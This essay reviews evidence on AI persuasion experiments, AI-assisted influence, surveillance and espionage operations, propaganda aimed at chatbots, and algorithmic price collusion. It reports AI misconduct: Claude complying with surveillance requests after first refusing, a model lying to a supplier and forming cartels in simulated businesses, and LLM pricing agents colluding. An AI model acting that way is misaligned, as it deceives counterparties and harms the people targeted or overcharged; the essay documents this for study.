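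The American experiment had more than 2,300 participants. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, report that about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* gives the same figure for a shift from Harris towards Trump. Whichever is right, the shift is well under half of the one AI produced on British policy questions, though the American conversations were also shorter. Few American participants changed how they planned to vote.

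The effect was small but larger than that of a typical campaign video in similar survey tests (Olejnik 2026, *Weaponising AI*). It was largest among people who had opposed the candidate, according to the commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters*. A campaign manager would expect the reverse from most advertising, which is better at rallying supporters than at winning over opponents.

The explanation seems similar to the one in the policy studies. The chatbots persuaded mainly by politely offering relevant facts, and they persuaded less when the researchers told them to avoid facts. The accuracy of the claims did not help predict how persuasive a conversation would be. In a commentary quoted by Nature Asia (2025), Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai add that the inaccuracies were uneven, even when the models were instructed to be truthful, because a model has better information on some topics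 than on others. A model could therefore favour one side without anyone intending it.

### What people know about the persuader

The evidence is poor that governments could protect people from AI persuasion by requiring labels on machine-written text. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling a message as AI-generated did not make it less persuasive. In the Nature study, participants' opinions shifted even though they knew from the start that an AI would try to persuade them.

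People seem to resist a persuader that they think has taken sides. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT tried, over three replies, to talk people out of economic misconceptions and towards the consensus among academic economists. It was less persuasive when participants believed it was politically biased. A useful label would then have to name whoever is paying for the message, which is far harder to enforce because a covert operator will not volunteer that information. The result also suggests that a chatbot's reputation for bias offers some protection at no cost, but only against bias that people have noticed.

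### From attitudes to action

Changing someone's attitude is easier than getting them to act on it. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) studied actions such as signing a petition. They found that AI's effects on attitudes and behaviour could be unrelated, and that conversations packed with information, which were best at changing minds, were less effective at getting people to act.

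The fourth of the 2026 experiments therefore used a different approach. It tested how well canvassers and AI could persuade people to give money to the charity Save the Children, for which the canvassers' firm had raised £824,297 over seven years. Participants could donate any part of the £1 bonus they received for taking part. The experiment used one AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, which was instructed to explain concretely what a donation would achieve. People who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more than a control group, over three times the 6.6 pence increase among people who talked to the canvassers. The AI persuaded more people to give, and those who gave donated more.

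This is the best evidence that AI's lead extends beyond answers on a questionnaire. But the sacrifice was very small, the cause was popular, and participants had received the money only a few minutes earlier. Joining a strike, disobeying an order or refusing to pay a tax is a much greater sacrifice. The arguments about domination depend on getting people to do things of that kind, or to stop doing them.

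### How long the effect lasts

Most of the effect of a conversation fades, and how quickly depends on what the conversation tried to change. Changes in feelings about political opponents fade fast. In one experiment in *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), 1,104 American Democrats spent five minutes with a chatbot that either explained how Republicans think about environmental policy or discussed cats and dogs. The conversation about Republicans increased warmth towards them, but most of the increase had gone a week later. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), most effects of AI conversations also did not persist, although a chat in which a supposed opponent agreed with the participant left some lasting change in views on the issues.

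Changes in attitudes to policies and candidates last longer. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues wrote again to everyone who had taken part in their four experiments. About two thirds of the participants in the three studies of attitudes answered, 2,782 people in all. The median time since the conversation was ten months for the first two studies and five months for the third.

| What AI tried to change | Time since the conversation | What remained |
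|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards the other party | 1 week | A faint trace |
| Preference between candidates | About a month | About a third |
| British policy attitudes, 2025 study | 1 month | 36% to 42% |
| British policy attitudes, 2026 studies | Median of 10 months | About 14% (12.9 points fell to 1.9) |
| Giving to charity | 4.5 months | No detectable effect |

The figure for candidates comes from Petrova (2025), *AI can change political opinions*. In the 2026 studies, the human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero, but AI's was still 1.5 points larger. AI's remaining effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 3.3 points, and the researchers had not preregistered the follow-up, so the size of the fall matters more than the precise share.

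The two sets of policy results suggest that the effect fades more slowly over time. About 14% of it remained after ten months, whereas almost none would have if people had kept losing 60% of the remaining effect every month. Some of the change therefore seems to last. This is a rough inference because the studies used different models and questions.

Participants in paid surveys sometimes give the answer they think the researchers want, which casts doubt on the whole method. The effect that remained after ten months is hard to explain that way, because few participants would still be trying to please the researchers over a conversation they had probably half forgotten.

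### From one conversation to an electorate

Suppose that 10% of an electorate had one such conversation, and that all the conversations pushed the same way. Averaged over every voter, including the 90% who never took part, the change would be:

0.10 × 12.9 ≈ 1.3 points at once

0.10 × 1.9 ≈ 0.2 points ten months later

If skilled people held the same conversations, the results would be about 0.7 points and 0.04 points. But no campaign could hire enough debaters to talk to a tenth of the country. At that scale the alternative to AI would be no conversation at all, so AI's contribution can be larger than the difference between its results and people's.

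A shift in attitude does not always change a vote. Someone who moves from 20 to 33 on a question about rail ownership still opposes it, and may base their vote on another issue. How many people change sides depends on how many began close to the middle. If the persuaded group's opinions were spread evenly from 0 to 100, a shift of 12.9 points would carry about 13% of them past 50, which is 1.3% of the electorate. If most opinions were near 0 or 100, hardly anyone would change sides. Planned votes seldom changed in the American part of the Nature study, which suggests that the 2024 presidential race was closer to the second case. But Lin and colleagues, whom Olejnik quotes, concluded from all three countries that such conversations can change how people intend to vote, so other elections may be easier to influence.

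A campaign needs its effect to last only until polling day, so conversations held in the final week would lose little to forgetting. A ruler who depends on persuasion needs people to keep agreeing for years, so losing 85% of the effect in ten months is a serious problem. The experiments therefore support the claim that AI could tip a close vote more than the claim that it could keep a ruler in control of a country.

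### What the experiments leave unknown

The illustration assumes that a tenth of the electorate would argue about politics with an AI. In an electorate of 50 million, that is 5 million people spending 14 minutes each, or nearly 1.2 million hours in total. Participants in these experiments took part because researchers paid them about £12 an hour. At that rate, the total would be about £14 million. A government or a rich party could afford this, but paying millions of voters openly would attract notice at once, and paying them secretly would be difficult. Without payment, most people would probably stop reading. People who sign up for paid surveys may also respond differently from those who never would, although AI's lead held in almost every subgroup that Hackenburg and colleagues examined. Field campaigns provide better evidence of reach than these experiments do.

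Nobody has tested whether the effects of repeated conversations add up, though the answer largely determines whether this kind of persuasion is only influence or something worse. If a second conversation only restores what a person has forgotten, monthly chats would never move anyone much more than 13 points from where they started. If the 1.9 points that survive each conversation add up, ten conversations would leave a shift of 19 points, and a patient persuader could move people a long way.

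The experiments also had only one persuader in each conversation, arguing for one position, while a voter in a real campaign would hear from several sides. Two equally persuasive chatbots might cancel each other out, which is the hope behind the symmetry reply, or they might leave people worse off than before. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that a rapid stream of claims could leave people unable to work out which ones matter, and two opposing streams would presumably make this worse. Whoever speaks first might also have a lasting advantage. Researchers could test all of this with their existing software by having the same person talk to both sides, and it is surprising that these large studies did not.

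Long-term companions are the hardest case to study. Harari's argument about intimacy concerns a system that someone has confided in for years, but every persuader in these experiments was a stranger who talked with the participant for only a quarter of an hour. A proper test would need an assistant that secretly slants its advice to thousands of users over several years, which no ethics committee is likely to approve. The companies that run such assistants could learn a good deal from their own records of users' conversations, but outside researchers would need the companies' permission to study them.

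## Influence, surveillance and hacking campaigns found in use

Unlike the persuasion experiments, a real campaign has to find its own audience, often on platforms that try to remove it. Some of the best evidence about these campaigns now comes from AI companies, because they can see what their customers ask for. The companies ban accounts they catch breaking the rules and publish selected cases a few times a year.

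Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, including nine influence operations. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts that probably operated from China. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* (October 2026) describes a Russian and an Iranian operation. Both companies rate operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6. Category 1 content stays in one community on one platform, and higher categories require wider exposure. The scale measures how far content travels, so a high rating doesn't show that anyone changed their mind. Anthropic did not measure opinions or votes in its nine cases.

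| Operation | Probable operator | Output | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake local news sites | Advertising agency in France | 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on about 70 sites | 2 |
| Malaysian election platform | Technology company in Istanbul | About 1,000 fake X accounts and a fake news site | 2 |
| Iranian "cognitive warfare" | Three state propaganda bodies | Manuals, campaign plans, posts in six languages | 3 |
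| Bangladeshi fake news | One person | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 invented stories | 3 |
| Impersonation of an Iranian activist | People tied to an exiled opposition group | Private chats, profiles of people in Iran | 2 |
| Kenyan political posts | One person, probably local | Tweets in batches of 50 | 1 |
| Campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood | One person working for UAE officials | About 300 fake influencer accounts, testimony for the UN | 3 |
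| Central African radio | Russian speaker in Bangui | Daily radio scripts and posts | 4 |
| Russian state-media desks | Four individuals | Articles, captions and voiceovers | None given |
| US debates on AI and tariffs | Two groups in China | Comments and cartoons on X | 1 |
| Fake journalists | Group in Iran, perhaps for hire | Almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets | 4 |
| Fake Latin American think tank | Group in Russia | Research reports, forged "leaks" | 5 |

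### Fake crowds and fake newsrooms

The Malaysian platform comes closest to the malicious swarm that Schroeder and colleagues warned about. An Istanbul company, BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, sold access to the platform. Its operators combined census figures with millions of voter records to profile voters in all 222 parliamentary constituencies, and chose to exploit race, religion and royalty. Their thousand fake accounts behaved like ordinary users for a while before the operators used them in the campaign. A fake news site, Malaysia Pulse, rewrote other outlets' articles, including some from Russian and Chinese state media, and published them under invented names.

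Claude, Anthropic's AI system, helped build the targeting system and the dashboards that ran the accounts, and it rewrote the news. Anthropic says this kind of apparatus would otherwise take a staffed office to build. One request was for a million artificial views on the prime minister's account, though Anthropic does not say that he knew of it. The dashboards recorded millions of views and likes for one senior official, but the fake accounts had generated them, and Anthropic could not verify the count. It found no sign that the content had spread to real communities. The voter records may also have been less useful than the operators thought, since personal data added little to persuasion in the experiments.

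The French agency, LKM Company, seems to have worked for any client who paid. Its system rewrote real news stories with opposite slants for different audiences, and more than 250 fake accounts commented on the rewritten articles. The work spanned 20 languages and would once have required writers fluent in each. In September 2025 its sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of each other, which helped investigators see that one operator ran all the sites. Most of the articles drew little visible engagement.

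In Bangladesh, one person rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news stories in fixed batches. The stories were for livestreams aimed at rural supporters of the Awami League, the party that lost power in 2024. The operator noted that "no one knows the news is fake". Anthropic found matching videos on several channels, but no evidence that they reached a wider audience and no proof that the party was involved.

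The two Chinese groups that OpenAI banned were cruder. One posed as Americans on X and complained that data centres were raising household electricity bills. The other made cartoons attacking US tariffs, with instructions to show President Trump and never Xi Jinping. ChatGPT wrote the comments, made the images and did office work for the operators, such as polishing their reports. OpenAI believes the first group worked at a private company with provincial governments as clients. Most of the posts OpenAI identified got little or no visible engagement, and it does not claim they shifted opinion. Any shift would have been hard to attribute to the posts, because many Americans already worried about electricity prices, and the fake accounts linked to genuine news stories.

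### Borrowed audiences

The operations that spread furthest used outlets that already had an audience. In Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, a Russian speaker ran the daily output of Radio Lengo Songo, a station the Russian mercenary company Wagner set up in 2017. The operator supplied pro-Russian and anti-French talking points, and Claude turned them into scripts and posts. Claude also drafted employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, and it helped score the staff's articles and recommend whom to dismiss. A newsroom would normally divide this work among editors and managers. Claude refused a request to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Anthropic did not measure what listeners came to believe.

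The four people working for Russian state media used Claude as an extra sub-editor. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova turned local news and opposition posts into Russian-language articles, and spread false claims about President Maia Sandu before the September 2025 parliamentary election. Related outlets then repeated the stories so that readers would think several sources had confirmed them. Of the texts that Anthropic could match to published ones, the least successful got about 2,000 views on Telegram, while others aired. Sandu's party kept its majority, but nobody measured how many votes it lost because of the stories.

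OpenAI's October cases depended even more on other people. The Russian group ran the Social Research Center, which claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America, according to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. The centre hired local people, who wrote most of what it published and apparently did not know they were working for Russians. The group's main aim was to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region. It used ChatGPT to forge "leaked" documents and write scripts for fake recordings, but mostly to write internal reports, according to OpenAI, quoted in Il Tempo's *Intelligenza artificiale, allarme propaganda* (2026).

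OpenAI gave this operation a 5, the first in its published reports, because politicians in several countries had probably commented publicly on its material. OpenAI says that in one case the operation fed tension between Ukraine and Poland. However, CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* reports that the operators also asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could take credit for but had no part in. Their superiors may have believed that the campaign achieved more than it did, and investigators who rely on its internal reports could be misled in the same way. A politician's comment is evidence that a claim reached them, but they may have found it useful without believing it.

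The Iranian group invented seven Western journalists and offered their articles to real publications. One of them, "Ervin B. Hoskins", claimed to be an American freelance writer, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reports that his account was based in Iran, according to Instagram data. The group used ChatGPT to polish the articles, write pitches to editors, and write fake reader comments. It became more active after the war between the United States and Iran began in 2026. OpenAI could not establish whether the Iranian government was behind the operation and thought it looked like the work of a commercial actor for hire, according to Hindustan Times' *Iranian operatives used AI to plant fake stories in US media*.

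Influence on officials is harder to trace. Anthropic linked the campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood to officials of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) with high confidence. Claude wrote testimony about the war in Sudan for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council, with instructions that neither should mention the UAE. Anthropic's overview says the testimony was part of a live session, but its account of the case says the company cannot confirm whether any of it reached the intended audience.

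### Working on a few people

Most of these campaigns broadcast posts to strangers, but two of Anthropic's cases used one-to-one conversation.

In one case, people tied to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group, had an AI agent read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and copy his style. The agent then held live political conversations with his contacts, who as far as Anthropic knows did not realise an AI was involved. The operators also analysed about 52,000 archived messages to build psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran. This comes close to the trusted persona that Schroeder and colleagues feared, except that the operators used trust that a real person had already earned. The operation was far smaller than the fake-news networks, and Anthropic has no data on whether it changed anyone's views.

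In the other, a Chinese operator who spoke no Arabic tried to recruit people in Syria who could report on Uyghur units in the new Syrian army. Claude helped to judge whom to approach, drafted messages in the local dialect, translated replies as they arrived and advised the operator on what to do next. William Watts did roughly this job for the East India Company in Bengal, and an intelligence service would previously have needed a trained officer who spoke the language to do it. Anthropic thinks, with low confidence, that the operator was a contractor for Chinese state security. Claude declined some of the worst requests, including help with covert interrogation. Anthropic does not report that anyone agreed to spy.

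False information can also reach decision-makers without going through the public. Citing CNN, Hindustan Times reports that false AI-assisted intelligence about a Chinese ship supposedly carrying nuclear components nearly led the US military to board the ship. Whether someone planted the claim or a system made a mistake, the incident resembles the false advice in Forethought's coup scenario.

### Propaganda written for chatbots

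In February 2024 VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, described a network of 193 websites that it named Portal Kombat. Others call it the Pravda network, after the word in many of its addresses. The sites almost exclusively republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels, in many languages. In 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a US research group, estimated that the network published at least 3.6 million articles a year. Few people visit the sites, so the group suggested that the articles were intended for machines, a tactic it called "LLM grooming".

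The network could affect a chatbot in two ways. Its articles could enter the text that companies use to train models, where their number might make a false claim look common. A chatbot that searches the web before answering could also find one of the sites and treat it as a news source. The second way is faster and needs far fewer articles, as long as little else has been written on the subject.

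Two tests from 2025 gave very different results. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, asked ten chatbots about 15 false claims spread by the network, and the chatbots repeated the claims 33% of the time. Maxim Alyukov and colleagues, in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, found that four chatbots repeated disinformation in 5% of their answers and cited the network's sites in 8%, usually with a warning that the source was doubtful. The citations appeared mostly in answers about obscure subjects that better sources had not covered.

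The choice of questions probably explains much of the gap. NewsGuard included leading questions and requests to write up the false claim as if it were true, which might come from users who already believed it. For ordinary questions on well-covered subjects, the lower figure seems the better guide. Neither test measured whether users believed the answers. Both used chatbots from 2025, so newer models may behave differently. Drozdiak (2026) reports in *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* that US officials still worried about grooming before the 2026 elections.

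If grooming did work, it would reach people through chatbots they already consult. But chatbot makers can block a list of known sites, which is much easier than finding thousands of fake people.

### Systems that tailor propaganda

In August 2025 Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson of Vanderbilt University publicised internal documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company with roots in the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The documents describe a system that gathers social media data, builds psychological profiles, and writes messages tailored to each person. It delivers them through realistic personas that adapt as the conversation goes on. GoLaxy had assembled profiles of 117 members of the US Congress and more than 2,000 other American public figures. The documents also refer to work on Hong Kong and on Taiwan's 2024 election.

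GoLaxy denied having built any bot network or psychological profiling tool, and said that it did not specially collect data on US officials. The documents are evidence of what the company offered its clients, and such companies exaggerate, as the Malaysian platform did with its "military-grade" advertising. They do not show that the system persuaded anybody, and no campaign against Americans has been discovered. The persuasion experiments are a poor guide here because they tested messages on thousands of ordinary people, not on legislators.

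The United States has looked for similar tools. In 2025 The Intercept published a wish list from US Special Operations Command, which oversees the country's special forces, that included AI agents able to influence foreign audiences and suppress opposing arguments. The list does not establish that the command has such agents. If both governments build these systems, the symmetry reply applies to them, although neither has any reason to protect the people of a third country from being targeted by both.

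### The US midterm elections of November 2026

The midterms were a reasonable test of the more alarming forecasts because they combined cheap AI tools, several hostile governments and a bitter campaign. Drozdiak quotes people familiar with US intelligence who said that Russia was the most aggressive foreign power before the vote and that China and Iran were also active. They were not sure that anyone was yet using the newest AI methods against the midterms. Yang's *X Suspends 13,000 Accounts Linked To China, Russia And Iran* reports that X suspended the accounts in October without publishing detailed evidence.

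Graphika, a firm that studies online networks, found that accounts posing as US voters were probably linked to Spamouflage, a long-running Chinese campaign. Tang (2026), in *Graphika finds China-linked Spamouflage accounts posing as US voters on X*, quotes the Chinese embassy's denial that China interferes in US elections. Tang also quotes Darren Linvill, a Clemson University researcher who tracks the campaign and sees "no chance" that it influences any real political debate. He thinks it is bad at imitating Americans and better at harassing Chinese people abroad into silence.

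Cyabra, a company that monitors social media, studied about 274,000 posts on four platforms about six U.S. election races in five states. It classified some 19,300 of 168,000 accounts as fake or coordinated. UA.News' *2026 U.S. Elections* (2026), citing The New York Times, reports that roughly one in nine posts about each race showed signs of inauthentic activity. In the race for governor of Georgia, bots wrote a quarter of the replies to two candidates' posts. Real users received 99.8% of the views on X. If fake accounts also wrote one in nine of the posts there, the average fake post got about a sixtieth as many views as the average real one. Cyabra could not say where the networks came from, and it found no evidence that they changed votes.

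American campaigns used AI far more openly. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, counted close to 300 AI-generated ads, most from the Republican side. Spending on such ads rose from about $50,000 in 2024 to more than $187 million, according to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway*. One ad showed the Texas Democrat James Talarico defacing a Bible with a crayon. Talarico won, and the Democrats won nationally by a wide margin, much as the polls had predicted. Researchers and strategists thought many of the ads were too absurd to believe and may have struck voters as manipulative.

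Small effects are hard to detect in a landslide. The effect of an ad that lost a candidate one point would not be visible in a race the candidate won by eight, and there was no comparable election without the ads. The result is evidence against the idea that AI-generated content can overwhelm a strong national mood. It is much weaker evidence about close elections, where, judging by Levin's figures, a small shift can decide the outcome.

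Saifuddin Ahmed of Nanyang Technological University told CNA that a slow loss of trust in institutions was a bigger threat than any effect on votes, partly because people can dismiss real evidence as fake. This is plausible, but trust in American institutions was falling long before generative AI, and a claim about slow decline is even harder to test than one about votes.

### Surveillance

Surveillance is a more direct use of AI for rulers than persuasion. To find out who its opponents are, a state needs people to read, listen and write files. In several of Anthropic's cases, AI replaced some of that labour.

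In Mali, a consultant probably based in Bamako used Claude to do most of the engineering on Lakana 360, a platform for the state intelligence service that covers about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks. It collects call records, texts and voice traffic, and can use a language model to write a dossier on any phone number. The consultant had the warrant requirement for these dossiers removed. The platform runs on the client's own computers with its own models, so Anthropic's ban on the consultant stopped the development work but not the surveillance.

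In China, one unit that collected intelligence on religious groups once needed many teams of analysts, but Anthropic says it had shrunk to a single office that produced thousands of investigations a month. Claude compiled files on Catholic cardinals, Tibetan Buddhists, Taiwanese Christians and members of Falun Gong, and the files included weaknesses that officials could exploit. In another case, Claude at first refused to process a weekly report on "stability maintenance", the official term for suppressing unrest. After further prompting, it produced guidance that named ten private citizens for measures such as close monitoring and coercive interviews.

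Two linked units of Iran's security apparatus used 16 Claude accounts. One unit claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in a year. It used Claude to analyse about 155,000 tweets and pick out 39 opposition accounts. The other unit had Claude write tools that harvested people's identities from social networks. Claude refused explicit requests to profile people, but it often complied with requests for software that did the same thing.

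These cases support Forethought's point that AI could replace officials who might otherwise leak or refuse. The numbers are probably large enough to help a government find organisers early, as Kulveit and colleagues feared. But people still have to act on the dossiers. Human Rights Watch and the US State Department have documented that Mali's security services detain and abduct critics, which takes officers and cells. AI surveillance is therefore better evidence that AI makes repression easier than that it allows control without force. Anthropic does not trace any particular arrest to these systems.

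### Espionage

The espionage cases show similar labour savings. A Russian-speaking group whose activity matches that of Midnight Blizzard, a known Russian espionage group, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly government and defence bodies in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It stole hundreds of gigabytes of data, including designs from drone makers. Chinese-speaking operators in Hunan, two of them undergraduates, targeted about fifty organisations. A lone French-speaking activist broke into at least 14 of 42 political parties, media outlets and related targets. The activist took from one campaign platform about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions, and built a website where anyone could search by name for people connected with a political movement.

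AI did much of the searching, programming and sorting that teams of specialists used to do, while people still chose the targets and decided how to use the results. This made espionage cheaper and let weaker groups do more of it. None of the operations used a wholly new kind of attack, and Anthropic notes that a person directed every step in several of the most serious ones. The operators gained knowledge from the thefts, and in a few cases money or leverage over companies, but no government gave up a policy because of them.

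### Growing output, thin evidence of persuasion

Those who find this record alarming point first to how much one person can now do. A few years ago, running 70 news sites in 20 languages or a national surveillance project took an organisation. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, told Bloomberg that AI helps foreign actors plan operations and choose audiences as well as write. The RAND war games, which tested a similar campaign, are a different kind of evidence, but the tools in Anthropic's cases show that the starting assumptions of such games are now plausible.

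Sceptics point out that these campaigns usually had very little effect. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that generative AI can increase both the quantity and quality of foreign propaganda but regards its influence on public opinion as an open question. Of the eleven rated operations, eight reached Category 3 or lower. The three with higher ratings used a radio station, real publications or unsuspecting employees, as propagandists did long before AI.

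The sceptics have the better case on mass posting. In the 2016 Russian operation on Twitter, in Cyabra's data and in most of the company reports, fake accounts produced plenty of content that hardly anyone saw. Their case is weaker on conversation, because the campaigns on record have rarely tried it on a large scale. Conversation did best in experiments, and posts with no engagement are weak evidence of what would happen if an operator chatted privately with a million voters.

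### Who gets caught

The record also omits campaigns that nobody detected. Suppose that 100 campaigns are running, 90 clumsy and 10 skilled, and that investigators catch 90% of the clumsy ones and 10% of the skilled ones. They would publish 81 clumsy cases and 1 skilled case. Readers would conclude that about 1% of campaigns are skilled, when the true share is 10%. These numbers are invented, but the record probably does understate the share of skilled campaigns, because skilled operators take more trouble to hide.

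Anthropic often detects operations while their operators are still preparing them, and it banned several before they could build an audience. Their low reach is partly a result of the bans, so it is not evidence that they would have failed. But Anthropic also says that it chose its most notable and novel cases, which makes typical misuse of its models look more sophisticated than it is.

Operators who run models on their own machines may never appear in a company's report. OpenAI has noted that Chinese "cyber special operations" emphasise locally run Chinese models, and it could not explain why the groups it caught had used ChatGPT. Companies can also have a stake in what they report. OpenAI needs data centres, and its June report concerned fake accounts that opposed data centres and others that accused OpenAI of leaking user data. OpenAI accepts that Americans have genuine concerns about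 electricity prices, but a reader could easily conclude that the opposition is foreign. Outsiders cannot check most of the underlying evidence because the companies hold the chat logs.

Independent checks exist. All Eyes on Wagner, an investigative project, tipped off Anthropic about the radio operation in Bangui and confirmed who was behind it. In the United States, public bodies that might do more of this have been shrinking. The government closed the intelligence centre that tracked foreign influence, and officials described weaker cooperation with states and industry before the midterms (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier*).

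The AI companies partly filled the gap with their own election monitoring teams. A separate UA.News article describes a study by the Brennan Center, a US law and policy institute, which found that popular chatbots generally refused to endorse election conspiracy theories but regularly produced text, images and video that could spread them. A company that counts only what its own staff notice would have little reason to record most requests for such material as a campaign.

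## Evidence on economic leverage: AI agents in markets, chips and access to models

AI companies could ban the influence operators they caught because the operators depended on a service the companies controlled. Economic control applies the same power to whole firms and countries. Whoever supplies something essential can raise its price, attach conditions or stop supplying it. Researchers have studied pricing and bargaining with AI agents in simulated markets. The evidence on refusing to supply comes from real cases in which governments and companies cut off customers.

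### Prices that nobody agreed on

Two sellers of similar goods normally push prices down, because either can win customers by undercutting the other. Both would earn more if prices stayed high, but competition law forbids them to agree on that. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) showed in simulations that software can reach high prices without an agreement. The simulated sellers used Q-learning, in which a program tries different actions and keeps a running estimate of the profit each one brings. After long practice against each other, the programs learned to respond to a price cut by cutting their own prices for several rounds, then gradually returning to the high price.

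Sceptics replied that Q-learning needs too much costly training for most real firms and that rivals can easily exploit it. Large language models need no extra training to set a price, so Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, repeated the experiment with GPT-4. Two agents each set the price for one firm over 300 periods. Each agent could see both firms' past prices and its own sales and profits. It did not know the demand formula or that its rival was software, and it could communicate only through its prices. It was instructed to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of cooperating.

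Prices consistently ended up above the competitive level, but how far above depended heavily on the wording of the instructions. When the instructions stressed profit a second time, the two firms together earned close to what a monopolist would. When the instructions included the point that undercutting a rival increases sales, prices were lower. To find out why, the researchers reset the simulation to an earlier period and replaced an agent's notes to itself. A note about avoiding price wars raised its prices, and a note about undercutting lowered them.

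In February 2026, Fish and colleagues ran the test again with GPT-5.2. Each unit cost 1 to make, the competitive price was 1.47 and the monopoly price was 1.92. The agents charged 1.79 on average, so buyers paid about 22% more than the competitive price. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) also found that agents choosing how much of several products to sell divided the products between them, so each faced less competition.

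Evidence from real markets is scarcer than evidence from the laboratory. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available. Where two stations competed, profit margins rose only if both had adopted the software. They had to infer which stations used it from changes in pricing patterns, so the result is less certain than the laboratory ones.

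High prices are still far from control, as the demand formula in the GPT experiments shows. If both sellers charge the price *p*, the share of potential buyers who buy from either of them is:

2*x* / (2*x* + 1), where *x* = *e*^(4(2 − *p*))

The formula implies that 94% of potential customers buy at the competitive price, 82% at 1.79 and 73% at the monopoly price. So even a perfect cartel loses about a quarter of them, who go without the product. A seller could demand obedience as well as money only if going without were much worse, as it would be for a hospital that lost its electricity. These experiments did not include such a product.

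The cartels were also unstable. When Fish and colleagues paired an agent given the profit-focused instructions with one given the undercutting instructions, the undercutter earned more. A firm that knew this would have a reason to switch to the undercutting instructions.

### AI shopkeepers

*Vending-Bench* (2025) tests whether a model can manage a simulated vending machine over a long period by ordering stock, paying fees and dealing with suppliers. Early results were erratic. Claude 3.5 Sonnet managed the machine well in its best run, but in its shortest run it wrongly concluded that a delivery had arrived, failed to restock, searched for a support team that did not exist and announced that the business was closing. It then emailed to protest that the daily fees were still being charged.

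In *Vending-Bench 2*, a harder version of the test, suppliers try to cheat the agent, deliveries arrive late and customers demand refunds, according to Epoch AI. Each model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year, and its score is its average final balance over five runs. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 finished with just over $8,000, compared with just under $5,500 for Gemini 3 Pro, according to Futurism. By July, Claude Opus 5 had averaged $11,182, TechFeed reports.

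Andon Labs, the company that built the test, also has a competitive version in which several models run machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay each other. In a round on 24 July 2026, the agents knew that their rivals were AI systems but not which models they were. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), they began coordinating prices once they learned that their machines would compete on a busy San Francisco street. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. TechFeed gives its final balance as about $7,400, ahead of Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with about $3,200. (Vending Times reports the $11,182 as if Opus 5 had earned it in this contest, but it comes from the solo test.)

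An earlier model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, came closer to economic control. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes how the model planned to turn a competitor into a wholesale customer and then dictate its prices. In its notes, the model wrote of "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". It also lied to a supplier about having a cheaper quote, and it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations. Nobody had told it to build dependence, but its goal was to make money, and dependence is a well-known way to do so.

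Less ruthless models may make less money. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 showed none of the deception or power-seeking seen in three earlier models, and that it also earned less. But the link between ruthlessness and profit is uncertain. TechFeed notes that Anthropic had described Opus 5 as the least deceptive of its recent models, and Opus 5 led the solo ranking.

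All these businesses are tiny. Most of the earlier tests listed in *AutoVend* (2026), a newer test of the same kind, simulate one online shop, one supermarket or one vending machine, and the largest has four online stores that share a warehouse. Early real trials were not much bigger. In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's office for about a month in 2025 and made odd mistakes. Later that year, Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) listed seven real machines with total sales of just over $14,000. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that the trials have since grown into AI-run stores and cafes. Simulated rivals cannot call the police, hire a lawyer or find another supplier, so beating them is easier than cornering a real economy.

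### Whether stronger agents win better terms

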